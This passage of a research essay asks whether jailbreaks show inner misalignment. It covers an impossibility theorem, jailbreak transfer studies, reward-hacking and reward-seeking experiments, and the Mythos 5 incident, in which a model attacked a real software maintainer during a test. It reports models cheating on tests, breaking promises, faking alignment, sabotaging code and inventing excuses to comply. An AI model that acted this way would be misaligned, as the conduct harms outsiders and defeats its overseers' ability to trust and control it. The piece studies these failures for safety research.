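These results show that the model contains information about the harm, which is less than "knowing" suggests. A jailbroken model may be like a building with a working smoke detector that isn't connected to the sprinklers. If so, its training failed to connect the recognition of harm to the choice of words. This is a real defect, but it doesn't require the model to want anything bad. It also doesn't show that all of a model's safety training is so easy to disconnect. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that finding a localised mechanism for some refusals doesn't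 mean that safety as a whole is an added filter.

### Swapped characters and deceived ones

A commenter on Andréoletti's post objected that it treated a language model as a single agent. The commenter argued that a model can play many characters, and that only these characters, not the model itself, can be aligned or misaligned. The DAN prompt, for example, tells the model that it is an AI that can "Do Anything Now". On this view, the prompt makes the model answer as a different character, and the helpful assistant may still have good values.

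Andréoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Alignment by default would have to make it easy both to give one character good values and to keep that character in charge when users try to replace it. He took jailbreaks as strong evidence that keeping the character in charge is not easy. He also took them as weak evidence that giving it good values is not easy, since some jailbreaks work without changing the character. The commenter agreed about the difficulty of keeping the character in charge, and cited work by Lu and colleagues on keeping models in character as a sign of progress.

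The objection therefore changes the explanation of what went wrong more than the conclusion that something did. Developers may have taught the assistant the right rule but failed to control when the model plays the assistant. This failure is as useful as a wrongly learned rule to a user who wants a nerve agent recipe. The difference matters for an agent working without an attacker, because an agent that learned the right rule might be safe for as long as it stays in character.

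Another commenter pointed out that someone with sound values can do terrible things if deceived. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because adults told him the attack was a simulation. Some jailbreaks resemble this. In one, a user claims that their late grandmother used to sing them the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little harm. One participant concluded that the assistant had been conned, and that such stories work only because it has learned a recognisable moral system.

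The reply was that most jailbreaks don't make the model believe anything that would justify the answer. For example, a sarin recipe is just as dangerous when the request is in Zulu. Neither side had figures on how common each type is, but a researcher could test a given story by replacing it with one of similar length and style that provides no excuse for answering. If the success rate stays the same, the excuse wasn't why the jailbreak worked. Ye and colleagues' results with absurd arguments suggest this is true of the attacks they studied.

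### What the impossibility theorem proves

The commenter who raised the many characters also claimed that mathematicians had proved jailbreaks to be unfixable. The proof is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The commenter first said it showed that if a model has any chance of some behaviour, a long enough prompt can raise that chance arbitrarily close to 100%, but retracted this after rereading the paper.

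The theorem gives each sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. It then describes the model, before anyone has prompted it, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

There are three assumptions:

- The weight α of the bad component is greater than zero.
- The bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever text came before.
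- The two components never become alike. In text written by P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average in log probability, however long the text already is.

Given these, for any small positive number ε there is a prompt after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

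The prompt is made of text that P₋ would produce. Each sentence is evidence that the text came from the bad component, and typically multiplies the odds of this by more than e^β. If α is about 1 in 500 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough. These values of α and β are within the ranges estimated for Llama models. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences to the bound.

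So the theorem guarantees only behaviour about as bad as the bad component's average. If 60% of P₋'s sentences scored −1 and the rest scored +1, γ would be −0.2, and the model might still behave well 40% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the model contains a component that stays bad after every possible prompt. We can divide any model into a better part and a worse part, but the worse part might not meet this condition. A model whose average score stayed positive whatever anyone wrote could not contain such a component. Qi and colleagues took a step toward a model like this by teaching one to recover from a harmful opening.

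Wolf, Avnery and colleagues imitated the bad component by training a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable. When the original model was given about three sentences of the copy's writing, it became disagreeable too. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. A real attacker would need a similar imitation, because nobody can extract the bad component itself.

The theorem concerns a type of behaviour, not a particular string, so another commenter was also wrong to dismiss it as showing only that a model can repeat something it has already said. But the same commenter was right that proving such an input exists does not by itself show that a system is insecure. Every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and the system is secure if finding that input takes too much effort.

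### Cheap attacks and wide searches

The theorem doesn't help Andréoletti's argument much, because it would apply equally to a model that had learned the right rule but kept a tiny remnant of bad behaviour. In a discussion of *Eliciting bad contexts*, one participant noted that controlling the internal numbers that represent one input token is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If every model has inputs that break it, we can't tell which models have good intentions by finding such an input.

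Andréoletti's examples are better evidence because they are easy to produce. Changing a request to the past tense requires no search, and it wouldn't mislead someone who understood the rule. Still, the post lists tricks that became famous because they worked, and users have tried a vast number that didn't. Developers could avoid this selection effect by choosing, say, 20 ordinary rewordings before testing a new model, then reporting how often each one works. A high average success rate would be good evidence that the model learned a narrow rule, while a single working rewording out of 20 would suggest a gap in a rule that mostly holds.

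### Whether other models have the same weakness

If a jailbreak reveals what safety training teaches, other models with similar training should have the same weakness. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models. It also used harmless prompts alone to measure how similarly each pair of models represents text. Attacks that worked strongly on one model tended to work on another if the two represented text similarly, and this pattern held for every very similar pair.

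Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, using refusals the imitator had written itself to preserve its refusal behaviour. Attacks developed on the imitator then worked better against the model it imitated, although the imitator had never seen that model's responses to harmful requests. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. *One Leak Away* (2025) supports this conclusion. It used the internal activity of a pretrained model to predict which jailbreaks would work on a customised version of that model.

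Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small models that others had pretrained, three on each of 25 collections of text. They gave every model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

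| What two models have in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | A prompt that nearly always breaks one does the same to the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Pretraining on the same text made little difference if the runs were separate. Even repeating a run with the same starting numbers and text order gave a correlation of only 0.844. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of model pairs from one pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.

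These results suggest a change to Andréoletti's conclusion. Safety training seems to have left part of the rule unspecified, with each model filling it in according to accidents of its pretraining. If training had taught all the models the same wrong rule, they should have failed on nearly the same prompts, but they didn't. The correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models shows that they also have a good deal in common, although some of this is because certain requests are easy to refuse and certain templates are strong.

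A jailbreak that works on many independently trained models is therefore better evidence about training methods than one that works on a single model, but it doesn't identify the cause. *JailBound* (2026) developed prompts on one Qwen model and tried them on many others. The prompts worked in 24% of attempts against one Llama model and 61% against a newer Qwen model, and they worked least often against models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *JailBound* cautions that this pattern doesn't establish that the models share weaknesses in how they refuse.

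### A wrong rule or a search for loopholes

Even if Andréoletti is right that a model refuses because of a narrow stand-in for the intended rule, the model might not tend to look for situations where the stand-in fails. The term "inner misalignment" can hide this difference. LessWrong's *Inner Alignment* uses it in a strict sense that covers only trained systems that are themselves optimizers. The broad sense can also cover a habit of opening replies with "I cannot", even if that habit doesn't optimize anything.

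Pope's criterion in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* is whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that would break its values. This directly addresses the difference between a jailbreak and a system exploiting its own objective, and it is a good answer to anyone who treats the existence of a jailbreak as proof of bad values. It is a less convincing defence of models that fail when a request is put in the past tense, because Pope's human examples involve torture and starvation, which are far more extreme than a change of tense.

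A system may also neither seek out nor avoid situations outside its learned rule. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the situations an agent meets by chance falls outside that rule. An indifferent agent would enter such situations about 100 times in a million tasks. One that avoided them would enter fewer, and one that sought them out would enter more, especially when breaking the rule helped it finish the task. A narrow rule alone predicts indifference. In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the situation, so the result doesn't show whether the system seeks out such situations, avoids them or is indifferent to them.

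Closing gaps in a rule also affects the two problems differently. If developers closed half of the gaps, an indifferent agent would fail about half as often, but an agent that searched for gaps might fail as often as before by using one that was still open. The search would be harmless only if the agent could reach no gaps in the rule. Jailbreaks are therefore relevant to loophole-seeking as evidence of the gaps a search could find.

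Some failures are harder to classify. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models trained to reason about mathematics or code sometimes invented innocent explanations for a harmful request and then complied. No attacker supplied the excuse, so the model seems to have moved towards a weakness on its own, but a model that had only learned to find a way to answer every question would do the same.

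## Checking whether models exploit loopholes without an attacker

If jailbreaks and reward hacking came from a single defect, the models that are easiest to jailbreak should also misbehave most when nobody is attacking them. Researchers can test this by training one fault into a model and checking for the other, or by observing how models behave on prompts that contain no attack. The evidence suggests a loose connection, because some kinds of training make a model worse in both ways and others in only one.

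### Insecure code and harmful requests

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained chat models further on a small, specialised set of examples (fine-tuning) to write code with security holes and not mention them. The models also began to give hostile answers to general questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It didn't appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

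Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, which behave roughly like jailbroken models but don't need a special prompt. The insecure-code models refused far more harmful requests than the models trained to comply, but gave worse answers to ordinary questions.

A developer who tested both groups only with harmful requests would therefore have misjudged which was safer for ordinary use. This is good evidence that compliance with harmful requests and unprompted bad behaviour are separate properties. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the insecure-code models learned by imitating fixed examples and had no evaluator's scoring to exploit.

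The educational version suggests why the training affected so much other behavior. Its code was also insecure, so insecure code can't be the whole cause. But in the original examples the assistant quietly harms a trusting user, whereas in the educational ones it does what the user wants. This fits the view of Marks, Lindsey and Olah that a chatbot is a character played by a language model. Training on a narrow task can change that character, which changes how the chatbot answers unrelated questions.

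### What learning to cheat on tests leads to

In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Without being rewarded for it, the model also cooperated with malicious people, pretended to accept its training while reasoning about other goals, and tried to sabotage code when it worked as an agent.

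The two failures seem connected here, since a model that had learned to exploit its evaluator also became more willing to help people do harm. Beigi and colleagues saw a milder version of this when training a policy only on coding tasks made it give in to users more often.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three changes that worked:

- They prevented the model from cheating in the first place.
- They made its later safety training more varied. Safety training on ordinary chat had fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks.
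- They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour didn't follow.

Inoculation prompting resembles the educational version of the insecure code, because in both the model learns the same narrow behaviour without learning that it is betraying anyone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the benefit to a smaller gap between what developers intend and what they reward. The paper describes inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy, and cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common fixes of this type could hide misalignment until a particular context brought it out.

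Most jailbreak tests are chats in which someone makes a harmful request and a judge reads the reply. This is a problem for anyone who relies on these tests, because a model could do well on them and still sabotage a codebase during an agentic task.

### Models that reason their way past a refusal

Yong and Bach, who found models inventing innocent explanations for harmful requests, used 313 plainly written requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them. After developers trained these models to reason about subjects such as mathematics, science and code, the figure rose to between 60% and 95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), but it was the same before and after the training.

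In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning contained an invented excuse. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model might suppose that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, they noted that the request was harmful or illegal, and when asked to label the requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time.

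The excuses also affected the model. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach stopped the model after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentence had raised an internal measure of willingness to comply by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentence changed neither by more than 0.2.

This may be a search for a loophole, or training may merely have made the model drift towards compliance. One example gives slight evidence of a search, since the model made excuses in five sentences and kept returning to its doubts between them before it complied.

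Drift explains more of the results, though. In the model that Yong and Bach examined most closely, the internal measure of compliance was already much higher at the last token of the request, before any reasoning had begun. Many harmful answers came with no excuse. That model's training examples didn't contain the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", so it hadn't copied them from there. Plausibly, training in problem solving made the model more inclined to answer, and the excuses helped it get past what remained of its refusal training.

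The effect of retraining supports the same conclusion. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the model's 1,000 reasoning problems and retrained it, after which it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe answers still had an excuse somewhere in the reasoning. The model still produced excuses but mostly stopped acting on them, which would be odd if it had been searching for a way to comply.

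These excuses can also jailbreak other models. Harmless training can therefore lead a model to write text that an attacker would otherwise have had to find, which is a case of transfer between an attack and ordinary use. But because no evaluator was fooled, this links jailbreaks to a side effect of training and provides little evidence about reward hacking.

### Whether a model tries to please its evaluator

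A model that pursues a high score and one that pursues its developer's intent behave identically as long as the evaluator rewards what the developer intended. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the evaluator rewards. This definition is close to Turner and Baker's theoretical description of an evaluation-seeking agent.

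The method is to change a model's beliefs and then observe its behavior. For example, to test whether a model favors its evaluator's preferences or its users', researchers would train two copies, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy learns that the evaluator prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and the second learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks that don't mention these preferences. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of code with double quotation marks from the first and second copies, R₁ − R₂ is positive when the model favors the evaluator and negative when it favors users.

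If the prompt stated the preference, which would be simpler, a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Teaching the model only what the evaluator prefers would be ambiguous, because a helpful model might assume that users like whatever the evaluator likes. This happened in early trials, so the researchers made the users' preference conflict with the evaluator's.

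To check the method, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please either the evaluator, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method picked out the right one in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favored the evaluator in three of the four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already favored the evaluator before this training.

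They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the evaluator more strongly than the earlier ones, whether the evaluator was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the evaluator, such as one between users and leadership, how strongly the copies favored one side changed much less.

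Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the evaluator rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the evaluator rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

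In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing a copy's belief about the evaluator multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and by about 68 in the late one. The late copy already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so by default it behaved as if finishing the task was what counted.

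The method also works on models that are known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the evaluator on short Python tasks rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader from the training than how to edit tests.

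These findings make a good result on a jailbreak test harder to interpret. A model might refuse harmful requests because it believes that refusals score well. It would resist jailbreaks while it held that belief, but it might stop refusing if it came to believe that the evaluator wanted something else or that no evaluator was present. The late copy of o3 broke the fewest promises, only 9%, when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so an evaluation that happened to create that belief would have made it look very safe.

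However, the trend comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. Either way, it would be wrong to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

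Other signs of reward-seeking don't depend on invented documents. In tests designed to elicit this behavior, the two copies of o3 reasoned explicitly about their evaluator in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the evaluator in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about an evaluator in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

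### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually make training more varied so that a model learns general lessons instead of narrow habits, but one general lesson it could learn is to find out what the evaluator checks and satisfy that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

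For example, suppose a policy can earn reward either through tricks that each work in only one environment or through reward-seeking, which works in all of them. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Each round of training makes whichever behavior earned the reward 1.1 times as common.

With 100 rounds in a single environment, the trick and reward-seeking both become about 13,800 times as common, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer than the trick. Splitting the same 100 rounds evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, gives each trick only 10 rounds, so each becomes 2.6 times as common. Reward-seeking still gets all 100 rounds and ends up about five times as common as any single trick.

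*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, describes a toy model with a similar result. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still take over if training is more varied. The boundary where it takes over is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of its initial frequency against the variety of training. The post presents the effect of variety in real training as a hypothesis.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a simple simulated policy in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. They then gave some actions an extra trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. They could predict its course with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.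 In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

where fitness, in this setting, is how much training multiplies an action's probability. If no action shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. The equation also suggests how a cheating model might pick up hostility that nobody rewarded, if text in which a character cheats tends to be text in which the character is hostile in other ways too.

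The argument from variety is incomplete because trying to do what the developer intended also works everywhere, so varied training should favour it over narrow tricks too. This strategy and reward-seeking earn different rewards only where the evaluator makes mistakes. If the evaluator is wrong on 1 task in 20, a reward-seeking policy gains an advantage only on that task. How far variety favours reward-seeking over good intentions therefore depends on how many errors the evaluators make and whether the policy can find them, so we again need to ask what an attack on an evaluator can reveal.

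### The Mythos 5 incident

The clearest recent case of serious misbehaviour without an attacker's prompt comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The conditions were deliberately permissive, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

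Nine of the 10 involved Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

No one had written a prompt to make the model do this. If the attempt had worked, the model could have passed the exercise without doing what the exercise was meant to measure, so the attempt has the form of reward hacking. But the exercise asked for hacking, so the model only had to decide whom to hack, which is a smaller step than hacking would be for an agent asked to book a flight.

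Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In its summaries, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated "personas". The researchers removed these misleading words before every replay and the model still attacked, so a problem like the one Liang and colleagues found with agents' notes can't be the full explanation.

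They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually said correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it simply continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 replays, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack cut this to 3 in 25.

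So the instruction changed the model's behaviour far more than the facts did, although the facts should have been enough. Five of the six other models compared showed the same gap between answers and actions, though for three of them it shrank or disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A question-only test would have missed most of this, and a standard jailbreak test might well have missed it too.

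When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it treated the project's 2026 dates as evidence that the world was fake, even though the model had been released in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

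They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that permits the model to finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. The behaviour resembles the excuses that Yong and Bach found. In both cases the model could recognise the harm but came up with a story in which it wasn't real.

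To find out how common the behaviour is, they built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, to give the model a reason to look for another way in.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
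| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The models' reasons matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it saw practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 listed several routes that had failed and was still considering what might make one of them viable. This looks more like planning than habit, but one excerpt chosen for clarity isn't enough to establish that.

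The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested, as reward-seeking would predict. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might act differently in a real network.

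These percentages don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary work. The researchers designed the exercises to offer a tempting but forbidden route, and the replays started from a point where Mythos 5 was about to attack. In that sense, the researchers also searched for situations that bring out a failure. But the original nine runs came from a routine evaluation not designed for this purpose, so the model could reach such a situation by itself.

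### Measuring both failures in the same models

A direct test would measure two rates in each of a varied set of models: how often a fixed set of jailbreaks works, and how often the model exploits a loophole in a task with no attack in its prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues measured something like the second rate in eight models but didn't test resistance to jailbreaks. Even with both rates, eight models would be too few. A correlation across eight models has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.36 across 30 models.

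A correlation between jailbreak and loophole rates could also mislead in either direction. Newer models tend to get more safety training of every kind, which could make both rates fall together even if the failures had separate causes. They are also more capable, which could help them both resist crude jailbreaks and find loopholes, hiding a cause that the failures share. A model that recognises tests may look good on both measures.

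Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deliberately changing one model, as Betley and colleagues did in their comparison. The models that Redwood Research trained to cheat would be a good place to start, because each has an unmodified original. Researchers could run the same jailbreaks on both members of each pair, and on a third copy that had practised the same coding tasks with tests it couldn't edit. The third copy is necessary because Yong and Bach found that even harmless training in reasoning can weaken refusals. If jailbreaks worked more often on the cheating copy than on the third copy, learning to exploit an evaluator would itself have weakened the model's refusals.

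Researchers should also run the experiment in the other direction. They could train a model to resist jailbreaks, then use reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where it can edit the tests, and count how many rounds pass before it starts cheating. If the jailbreak-resistance training didn't delay the cheating, a developer could not count a better jailbreak score as progress against reward hacking.
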